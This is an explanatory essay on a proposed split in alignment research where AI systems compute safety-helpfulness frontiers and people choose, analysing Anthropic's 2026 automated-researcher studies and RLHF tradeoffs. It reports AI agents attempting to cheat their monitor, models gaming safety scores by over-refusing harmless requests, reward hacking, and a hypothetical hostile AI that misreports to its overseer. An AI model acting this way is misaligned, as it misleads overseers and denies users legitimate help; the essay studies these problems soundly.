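# AI computes the tradeoffs, people choose among them: a proposed division of labor in alignment research

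## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Until recently, people did almost all of this research themselves, but AI agents now do some of it. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), a Transformer article on the state of safety research, reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. The companies that build these models expect to hand over much more of the work, so someone has to decide which parts people should keep.

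Most decisions about how to train or deploy a model give up some of one good thing to get more of another. For instance, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests more firmly will usually refuse some harmless ones too. In the proposed division of labor, AI systems work out which combinations of goods are achievable and how much of one must be given up to get more of another, and people decide which combination to accept.

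The proposal is appealing largely because the two jobs seem so different. How much helpfulness a model loses for each reduction in harm seems to be a factual question. Many agents can work on it in parallel, doing the tedious work of training and testing the model under a few hundred different settings, and someone else can rerun the work to check it. How much helpfulness is *worth* losing seems to be a different sort of question, because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer. The arrangement therefore promises the speed of automated research while leaving the decision to people. Whether it delivers depends on details that are easiest to see in a small example.

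### Five models and a frontier

Suppose a laboratory trains five versions of a model and gives each two scores out of 100, one for helpfulness and one for refusing harmful requests.

| Version | Helpfulness | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 84 | 78 |
| C | 80 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 92 |
| E | 82 | 70 |

Each version is an *option*, meaning one achievable way of doing the task. Elsewhere, an option might be a filter setting or a rule for allocating organs. The five versions together make up the *option set*, all the options the laboratory considered. It excludes any version that nobody trained, however good it would have been.

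Helpfulness and refusal are the *axes*, the quantities on which the laboratory compares its options. A *metric* is the particular measurement that stands in for an axis, such as the share of answers that graders found satisfactory on a fixed list of questions. The choice of metric matters because it can hide a model's faults. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score. Its *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, lowers only the helpfulness score, and only if the list includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a parent asking which cleaning products are poisonous. If the list omits such requests, an overcautious model looks better than it is, and later calculation can't correct the error.

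B is more helpful than E (84 against 82) and refuses more harmful requests (78 against 70), so anyone who wants more of both has no reason to pick E. E is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option beats it on at least one axis and matches or beats it on all the rest. In symbols, if v<sub>i</sub>(X) is the score of option X on axis i, then X dominates Y when v<sub>i</sub>(X) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>(Y) for every i and v<sub>i</sub>(X) > v<sub>i</sub>(Y) for at least one i. No version dominates A, B, C or D. These four form the *frontier*, or Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A gain on one axis along the frontier always means a loss on the other. Moving from A to B loses 6 points of helpfulness and gains 18 points of refusal. Moving from B to C loses 4 and gains 2, a much worse rate, and moving from C to D loses 10 and gains 12.

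The *operating point* is the option on or near the frontier that the laboratory puts into use. The *mapper* computes the options and their tradeoffs, and the *chooser* picks the operating point.

Eliminating E required no judgment about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which is why this step looks suitable for a machine. But the result depended on the axes and the set of options. If E ran at a tenth of the cost of the others, adding cost as a third axis would put it back on the frontier. A sixth version scoring (86, 82) would dominate both B and C.

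### Weights, floors and full frontiers

The three common ways of choosing an operating point from the table differ mainly in when someone makes the value judgment.

The laboratory can decide in advance that helpfulness counts for some fraction w of the total and refusal for the rest. It then computes a *weighted sum* for each option, a single score equal to w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × refusal, and chooses the option with the highest score.

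| Version | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0 | 78.0 | **84.0** |
| B | 80.4 | **81.6** | 82.8 |
| C | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| D | **83.2** | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| E | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

D has the highest score when w is below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, and A above that. C never has the highest score, although no other option dominates it. It scores exactly 80 at every weight, and either B or D always scores higher. On a chart, the straight line from D to B passes through (80, 82), two points of refusal above C. Maximizing a weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge formed by such lines, the boundary of the convex hull, and C lies inside it.

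Whether that is a defect depends on whether the laboratory may mix its models. If it may, it can send five requests in seven to B and the other two to D, at random, and get an average of (80, 82), which dominates C. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, make the general point that where random mixing is acceptable, the options a weighted sum can find are enough to build all the others. They add that mixing often isn't acceptable, since patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. Mixing looks bad here too, because a user whose dangerous request was refused by D could ask again and hope for B.

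A small change in a weight can also have a large effect. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces D with B, a swing of 14 points on both axes. The meaning of a weight also depends on units. Suppose the laboratory reported refusal on a scale of 200 instead of 100, doubling every score in that column. The models would be the same, but a weight of 0.6 would now select D instead of B. Hayes and colleagues make the related complaint that doubling the reward for one objective does not double how much of it the trained system delivers. The people setting the weights are therefore guessing at results. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) explains that designers still usually fix the weights beforehand and adjust them by trial and error, because full sets of solutions take a lot of computation.

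With a *floor*, the laboratory sets a minimum on one axis and maximizes the other. It often enforces the floor with a *gate*, a pass/fail test that rejects every option below the minimum. If the floor on helpfulness is 80, A, B, C and E pass, and C has the best refusal score among them. A floor can therefore select C, which weights can't. At a floor of 82 the choice becomes B, and at 85 only A is left, with a refusal score of 60. Someone who picks 85 because it sounds sensible gives up 18 points of refusal compared with B for one more point of helpfulness, and may never find out.

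The proposal uses the remaining method, which is to compute the whole frontier first and choose afterwards. The chooser sees A, B, C and D with their scores and picks one. People who set weights or floors have to settle the value question before the frontier is computed, without knowing what their settings will make them give up. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), a paper on training one system to cover many tradeoffs, argues that because the frontier does not depend on anyone's preferences, the chooser can review all of it, know the consequences of each option in advance, and switch to another later without retraining.

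Hayes and colleagues make the same argument more strongly, objecting to the habit of blending every objective into one reward and adjusting it until the behavior looks acceptable. This tests only a few blends, so it may miss a much better option. In one study they cite, a single blended reward produced acceptable controllers for a wet clutch, but a later study tried several and found better ones. A blended reward also makes behavior harder to explain afterwards. If a household robot smashes a vase, it is much more helpful to know that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point than to know that swerving scored 3.451 lower. Their strongest objection is that setting the reward in advance means "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers." For a reservoir that has to serve farmers, power stations and people living on the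 shore, they would rather compute a set of good policies and let a local council or government choose one.

But a full frontier can be enormous. Although their argument might suggest computing all of it, Hayes and colleagues generally advise collecting whatever is already known about the user's preferences and then computing only the options that could turn out best given that knowledge. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it means that some questions about values come in before the tradeoffs have been computed.

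The other way to handle a large frontier is to explore it a piece at a time. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), published in October, describes a tool of this kind built at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The user types a request in ordinary language, a language model turns it into settings for an optimization program, the program returns a solution, and the user reacts. In one demonstration, the user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time and got €9,000 and 36 minutes. A request for something nearer 30 minutes returned €25,000 and 34 minutes. The user found that too expensive, asked for something in between, and got €14,000 and 35 minutes. By asking, the user learned how much a faster delivery would cost without having to assign weights to cost and time.

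Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with another AI agent, rather than a person, as the decision maker. A hidden formula scored each solution the agent was shown. The agent looked at only five to seven solutions per session on average, compared with roughly nine to twenty-five with two established methods. But when the formula was nonlinear, its final picks with ParetoChat were the worst of the three methods on all four kinds of test problem. Longer sessions improved the results. On problems with three objectives and a linear formula, the number of runs that ended on the best option rose from 1 to 9. These tests give evidence about searching, but they can't show whether people choose well this way, because the agent's preferences came from a fixed formula. Ceyhan grants that real preferences may be incomplete and may change as someone learns what is available.

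The demonstration also shows how a value judgment can slip in unnoticed between a user's request and the program's computation. ParetoChat turned the request for an equal balance into equal weights. With equal weights, B and D tie for first among the five models at 81 each, ahead of C, which scores exactly 80 and 80 and is surely what many people would mean by balanced.

### Who keeps the choice, and for how long

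In AI the idea grew out of plans to automate alignment research altogether. OpenAI's Superalignment team announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. The team later disbanded, but Jan Leike, who co-led it and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, still has a similar aim. According to Transformer, he hopes for a model that is as good as people at this research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how such a plan would run. Agents do the experimental work on each new generation of AI, which then helps study the next, and people hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. In the early stage, agents optimize against alignment metrics while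 people set the targets and the research directions. That is close to the proposal, but in this plan it is temporary. Anthropic's experiments in 2026 already follow this pattern. Its *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score experiments meant to make another model behave better, raised safety scores while preserving capability.

The usual argument for having agents take the metrics first comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clearly defined quantity improved, such as a model's honesty score or the rate at which it games its tests. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was informative or an interpretation fits the rest of the data. But experiments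 provide evidence against bad ideas, and people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. He puts much of alignment research in this category and calls it empirical. Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about them, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the far future. People have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work. Carlsmith therefore expects number-go-up work to be the easiest to evaluate, and hence to automate, followed by empirical research, and he worries most about conceptual research.

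Computing a frontier is number-go-up work on two or more axes at once, but choosing the axes is a different kind of work. Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws this distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November by the research organization Forethought. He separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, meaning work to make particular systems better behaved. Designing benchmarks and metrics is currently closely intertwined with running experiments, and is often the hardest part. He still classes it as conceptual work, because one can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research without automating this part. If that happens, he argues, specifying the right numbers to aim for becomes more urgent, since a great deal of cheap labor will soon be aiming at them.

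Others say outright that this part stays with people. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, LessWrong contributor frmsaul (2026) wants AI to take over tasks where the goal is to raise a metric, but adds that human researchers still have to decide "which metrics are worth maximizing and why." In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) says the bottleneck is turning a vague concern into a precise question, for example defining deception tightly enough that a test for it tests the right thing. He expects AI to be useful for suggesting twenty candidate definitions but a person to be needed to pick one, and he doesn't expect this to change much within 18 months of March 2026. He admits that the quantitative evidence on this is thin.

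These claims are about what AI can't do yet, and they will become outdated as AI improves. In the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents invent the metrics too, and people are in something like the position of a funding body reading reports on its grants. Cotton-Barratt thinks that speeding up the automation of conceptual research would probably be good, if it can be done. Neither he nor Carlsmith claims that people are entitled to keep the choice of what to measure.

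In alignment research, the proposal is more often implied than argued. It's hard to find anyone in the field who explicitly defends or attacks it. The explicit versions come from neighboring subjects. Some scholars of climate policy compare the expert adviser to a cartographer, and computer scientists have suggested the same division of labor for fairness in predicting crime. The complaint about engineers from Hayes and colleagues is also relevant, and it would still apply to more capable AI. An engineer who sets the reservoir's weights is guessing at a government's preferences, and an AI that guessed better would still be making a decision that belongs to the government.

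The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives a further reason, which is that there may be no correct weights to find. Imagine that a laboratory's board cannot say whether B or D is better. If the two were equally good, any improvement would break the tie, and the board should prefer a slightly better B, at (85, 78), to D. If it still has no preference, B and D are *incommensurable*, and no further experiment will find the number that ranks them. Wang thinks this can happen even among experts who agree completely about values, because several different weightings may all be permissible. Some philosophers hold instead that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant. On their view, a well-informed AI might one day know the answer, and the case for human choosers would have to rest on authority alone.

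Wang also describes a study of liver allocation in the United States that may be the clearest existing example of the proposal in practice. Researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules for how far a donated liver should travel, plotted each by deaths, regional inequality and distance, discarded the dominated ones, and left the choice to the policy community. Once someone picks a rule, it ranks the patients for every liver without further deliberation. Choosing the rule beforehand addresses one of Wang's worries, that people cannot step in on each hard choice when choices come as fast as they do in driving. His other caution, that a frontier does not separate hard choices from easy ones, is harder to address. Preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake can both be undominated, and a list of undominated options does not show that choosing the cake would be absurd.

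Mapping the tradeoffs also has a problem, which Bowkis and colleagues call measuring what you care about. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system and count the harm, so they test stand-ins and then judge how much the stand-ins reveal. Tasks that look mechanical also involve smaller judgments. An agent that probes a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and any of these decisions can move a point on the chart. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes the problem worse, because when agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

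How much this matters depends on the axis. They address the hardest case, which is estimating whether a future system is secretly pursuing its own ends. A refusal score on a fixed set of requests is much closer to a simple count, and a laboratory that doubts the score can read the transcripts. The harder it is to measure an axis by counting, the less the map is a plain matter of fact, and the axes people care about most in alignment tend to be very hard to measure that way.

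The same chart of four points can therefore come from very different arrangements, and five questions help to tell them apart. They apply to a company setting a misuse filter as much as to a committee deciding who gets a donor lung. Who set the axes and the metrics? Who was the mapper, and did the mapper have a stake in the result? Who chose? Could the chooser see the whole frontier, a shortlist, or only a single recommendation to approve or reject? What had somebody already settled, by setting a weight or a floor or by choosing which versions to train, before the chooser saw anything?

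## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research largely on their own. In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments and built on the results, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers. That problem has a single goal, so nobody had to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another. The August study raises that question, because training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things.

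In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could reduce ten familiar failures in small language models while keeping the models capable. They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised title and wording are more careful. They changed their claim to improve safety "while preserving general capability" to "largely preserving". They had also written that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. They now write that benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance determine this, which is more accurate because people specified them. The main results and the figures for lost capability are the same in both versions.

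### How the agents searched

The ten failures include deception (stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each failure, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks and a small open model that did badly enough on them to leave room for improvement. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel to improve that model until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed.

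Each agent repeated the same cycle. It read a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code against the rules, which banned using benchmark data or copying behavior from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

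The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers. For each benchmark,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423, or about 29% of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which means multiplying them together and, for three benchmarks, taking the cube root. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 5% would score about 26%, although the ordinary average is 42%. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark would score zero.

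Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that agents couldn't win by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Like the weights in a weighted sum, the geometric mean contains a value judgment, because it counts going from 5% to 10% on one benchmark as much as going from 30% to 60% on another. That rule may be sensible, but people chose it before any agent ran.

The winning methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest figure, and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), the highest. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the humans worked on, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans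 couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

For that reason Chen and colleagues present the contest as evidence for a "division of labor" rather than as a direct comparison. In this division, "a human chooses or builds the benchmarks a failure is scored on", agents find promising methods, and humans refine them. Thirty runs in which the researchers started the agents with a human idea to develop did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

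This setup is close to the proposal, except that nobody chooses an operating point. The agents pushed safety as high as they could while staying above a capability floor, and the leaderboard ranked every method that cleared it. They did not produce a frontier of safety against capability for a person to choose from. For some later tests, the researchers selected the leading method that scored highest on the unseen safety benchmark. The decision about how much capability to give up for safety was therefore made when the capability floor was designed.

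### How much capability the gate let go

The gate used three tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as using a required format. The researchers used 300 questions from MMLU and 200 items from each of the others. Scores on so few items are uncertain, so they put a 95% confidence interval around each score. The gate rejected a method only if the trained model's interval on at least one test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

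Suppose an untrained model passes 75% of 200 items, which gives an interval from about 69% to 81%. A trained model that passes 65% has an interval from about 58% to 72%. The intervals overlap, so the trained model clears the gate despite a ten-point drop. The gate rejects it only if its pass rate falls to about 62% or lower. The allowed drop depends heavily on the number of items.

| Items in the test | Largest drop from 75% that passes |
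|---|---|
| 50 | about 26 points |
| 200 | about 13 points |
| 800 | about 6 points |
| 3,200 | about 3 points |

Chen and colleagues give a similar figure for their own gate, which allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The methods they report used much of that allowance. IFEval scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). MMLU scores held steady or rose on eight of the ten and GSM8K scores on seven, although GSM8K fell by 10.0 points in the reward-hacking run.

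Any one of those drops could be partly noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for ten drops out of ten, even given that some of the runs shared a model and therefore a baseline. The gate was also more lenient than it had to be at that sample size. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. In the 75% example, an ordinary test of the difference would flag any drop of more than about nine points.

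The researchers kept the tests small enough that all three would run in minutes on one GPU, because they had to repeat them for every method. That is a reasonable way to run hundreds of experiments, but it means that limits on computing helped set the operating point. If asked whether to give up 12 points of instruction-following for less deception, the researchers might have agreed, or they might have asked how much deception they could remove by giving up only 6. Nobody asked them, so the tradeoff was set by the gate. A larger test on just the ten winning methods would have taken little compute and narrowed the uncertainty, though it couldn't have recovered the options that the agents would have found under a tighter gate.

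Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged." Anthropic weakens this caveat in its own summary, where it announces fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Further down, it acknowledges that it checked only a limited set of capabilities and that accepted methods may have damaged others. That is true, but instruction-following was one of the capabilities it did check.

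### Moving the limit on refusals

Tests of math and general knowledge don't catch over-refusal, so the researchers added a separate gate for it in some experiments. In one, they had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks and scored each team on a single benchmark. Many of the trained models did well on their benchmark just by refusing more. On HarmBench, the methods the gate rejected closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 0.06, below the floor of 0.58.

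A model that refuses 94% of harmless requests is useless, and rejecting it is an easy decision. Setting the floor at 0.58 takes more judgment, because a model could refuse about four in ten of those requests and still pass. Whether that is too many depends on how alarming the requests sound and what the model is for. The same search with a floor of 0.50 or 0.70 could well have produced a different winner.

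Two larger experiments show how much the position of the limit matters. The researchers had twelve agents work for a week on GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Petri scored their work. It is an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios to try to draw bad behavior out of the trained model, and another judges the conversations. The judge also rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). The gate rejected a submission if the lower end of its over-refusal interval was above a limit based on the untrained model's rating.

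| Model | Submission | Safety score | Over-refusal (95% interval) | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Best accepted | 21.61 | 1.047 (1.024–1.071) | 1.024 | Accepted |
| 32B | Highest-scoring | 48.02 | 1.871 (1.719–2.028) | 1.024 | Rejected |
| 72B | Best accepted | 38.66 | 1.015 (1.004–1.030) | 1.005 | Accepted |
| 72B | Best of those rejected for over-refusal alone | 42.81 | 1.034 (1.011–1.061) | 1.005 | Rejected |

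On the 72B model, raising the limit from 1.005 to 1.012 would have admitted the submission that scored 42.81. That submission, which beats the actual winner on nine of the ten harms, would have won. Lowering the limit to 1.003 would have eliminated the actual winner too. Both changes are smaller than the sampling error in the ratings, which run from 1 to 10.

The 32B case is more interesting because the tradeoff is large enough to argue about. The rejected submission closed 57.8% of the gap on self-harm and 43.2% on giving harmful help, compared with 13.3% and 9.4% for the accepted one. It did worse only on child safety, closing 30.9% compared with 37.8%. The frequency of extra refusals depends on how the judge's ratings were distributed. If the judge gave every conversation either a 1 or a 10, an average of 1.871 would mean a 10 in roughly one conversation in ten. If the bad ratings were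 all 5s, which the judge gave for excessive caution about ambiguous requests, it would mean a 5 in roughly one in five. These conversations were adversarial, so the rate in ordinary use might be quite different. A company selling a general assistant would probably reject this tradeoff, while one running a public chatbot on a narrow subject might accept it.

Chen and colleagues defend the gate by arguing that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. The results support this, since 69 of the 73 submissions rejected in the 32B run failed on over-refusal. The researchers also found that reducing one of the ten harms rarely conflicted with reducing another, and more than a third of the submissions on the 32B model reduced all ten. They conclude that the main conflict was between reducing the harms as a group and keeping the model willing to help. The proposal would have a person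 decide that tradeoff, but in these runs a limit fixed in advance decided it.

The researchers also tried having a current model train a stronger successor, which is the case that matters most for the plan to hand over alignment research. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

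Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score. The researchers also caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured. This run had more gates than the small-model runs. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognize a test, since a model that recognizes a test could behave well only during the test. Each gate is reasonable, but each also excludes solutions that someone might want. The first, for example, rules out a solution that makes the model a little more sycophantic but much less deceptive.

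### Options the agents never tried

Gates can hide good options from the chooser, and agents can also fail to find them. If an agent reports a wrong score, someone can catch the mistake by rerunning the method, but this check can't reveal methods the agent never tried. In the earlier example, a laboratory that never trained the sixth version would see a frontier that looked complete.

The agents searched quite narrowly. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the dominant literature on each failure. They also gave the five agents on a jailbreak team five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about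 20 methods.

There is some evidence that this narrowness hurt the results. In two further runs, the researchers allowed a method to go ahead only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. On power seeking, the new winner matched the ordinary leaderboard's top method on the benchmarks and was far safer in the Petri audit, so it dominated or nearly dominated that method on those two measures. On sycophancy, the new winner did better on the benchmarks and worse in the audit. With one run of each kind, this is only suggestive, but it shows that a search over 150 or more methods can miss a much better one.

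Restricting what the agents may try can limit results even more. On sycophancy, agents with complete freedom closed up to 26.4% of the gap. Agents that could build any training data but had to use plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, never closed more than 4.5%. In the Opus experiment, Sonnet 5 could likewise write training data but couldn't propose new training methods. The sycophancy result comes from one small model and may not carry over, but it is a reason to doubt that 65% was close to the best achievable.

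A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for attempted cheating, although none of these became a reported result. The monitor was a Claude model, as were the agents that surveyed the literature, proposed the methods and approved the code, and the model that conducted and judged the Petri audits. The models checking the work may therefore miss the same mistakes as the models doing it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same weights, training and data tend to make related mistakes, and that a body of evidence can mislead when people treat such mistakes as independent.

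*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses a medical example to study how far to rely on a mapper that might be mistaken or misaligned. A designer decides which patients should have a risky treatment, gaining 1 for each patient it helps and losing 1 for each patient treated needlessly. The designer knows that the treatment would help 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treating everyone would lose 0.2 per patient on average, so without further information the designer treats nobody and scores 0.

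The designer gives an AI some attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this truthfully. The designer treats them and gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim is consistent with everything the designer already knows. The designer treats the larger group, helps nobody, and loses 0.6 per patient.

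Checking the AI against known facts therefore isn't enough to make it safe. Restricting the share of patients its report can affect does limit the damage, but it also limits the potential benefit. If the treatment would help only 25% of patients, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause needless treatment for at most 1%. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best case against the worst case for every possible choice of attributes, and the undominated choices form a frontier that runs from trusting the AI to ignoring it. The choice along that frontier depends on how much weight the designer gives to the worst case. This is a value judgment about the AI that maps the tradeoffs, so that AI should not make it.

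The points that a laboratory has rerun correspond to the known treatment rate, and a map can agree with all of them and still mislead about the rest. A laboratory can limit the damage as the designer does, by letting unchecked results affect only a small part of what it does. The comparison with research agents is imperfect, however. The AI in the model can't leave anything out, because the designer decides which attributes it sees. A research agent chooses which options to test, so the model probably understates the problem. The model also assumes a hostile AI that knows the truth, and nothing in the August study suggests that the agents were hostile. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a dangerously misleading case for a system's safety even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

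### Drawing the frontier from the logs

The harness did save the code and score of each method, including the ones the gates rejected. Someone with those records could plot every method's safety score against its instruction-following or its over-refusal, discard the dominated ones, and show a person the rest, all without training another model. Chen and colleagues did part of this when they compared the rejected 48.02 submission with the accepted one on each harm. They also plotted every submission and marked the rejected ones that outscored the winner. But they plotted them in order of submission, so the plot shows each one's safety score but not its instruction-following or over-refusal.

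A replot could also include the audit, which might change which method looks best. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middle method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. The audit showed no improvement from the middle method to the top one. If the middle method also followed instructions better, a person who saw all three measures might well prefer it.

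The replotted frontier would still have flaws. The agents were trying to pass the gate, so they had little reason to look for the best model that refuses slightly more than the limit allows. The rejected submissions show that such models exist, but probably understate how good they could be. Noise would also distort the frontier, because some methods that appear undominated will have been lucky. And the records may be hard to use. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy agent output, and people who read the logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

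Repeating the search at several floors would address the first of these flaws, and for small models it would take fairly little compute. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 GPU-hours, so five floors would take about 375, plus the time for scoring. But the 32B search, with twelve agents using eight GPUs each for a week, takes about 16,000 GPU-hours for a single floor. At that scale, a laboratory would have to ask its chooser which floors were worth exploring before it had a map of the tradeoffs to show them.

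## Helpfulness and harm in training language models

People who train models were already familiar with the tradeoff between avoiding harm and staying helpful, which Anthropic's refusal gates settled in 2026. Since 2022, researchers have developed several ways to train models at different points along this tradeoff. The newer methods also let developers move to another point after training with little extra work, which brings ordinary model training fairly close to the proposal.

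The standard training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *preference model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

### Mixing two kinds of feedback

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to behave badly, such as by helping them plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply.

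To measure the tension, the researchers trained preference models on eleven mixtures of this data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. They tested every model on both kinds of comparison. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have guessed right about half the time, so these models had learned preferences that led them to the wrong choice. Harmful replies often do what the user asked, so a model trained only on helpfulness can come to prefer them.

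Bai and colleagues found less tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in larger preference models. They trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger models did better on both kinds of comparison and depended less on the mixture of the two in the training data. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness in training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the tradeoff comes from a lack of skill, and the curve for one model size is a poor guide to the curve for another.

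These figures measure the judges, and an assistant trained to score well with a good judge can still behave badly. Many of the team's early assistants recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, probably because refusing is easier to learn than helping. They partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts by hand until the behavior looked better.

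Changing the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data couldn't easily produce the assistant the researchers wanted, a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the worse reply at each turn, so the data taught models what to avoid but contained very little about how to respond well to a bad request.

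### A limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the mixture with an explicit limit. They trained two judges. A reward model R scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model C scores how harmful it is. Crowdworkers had also labeled every answer safe or unsafe, and the training of the cost model used those labels to place its zero point, so that a positive cost means unsafe. The language model then learns to solve

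maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and d is a number that someone sets beforehand. Raising d forces the average cost further below zero. Moving d and training again gives another point on the curve. The notation can trip people up, since *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit as E[C] ≤ d, and there raising d makes the model *less* strict.

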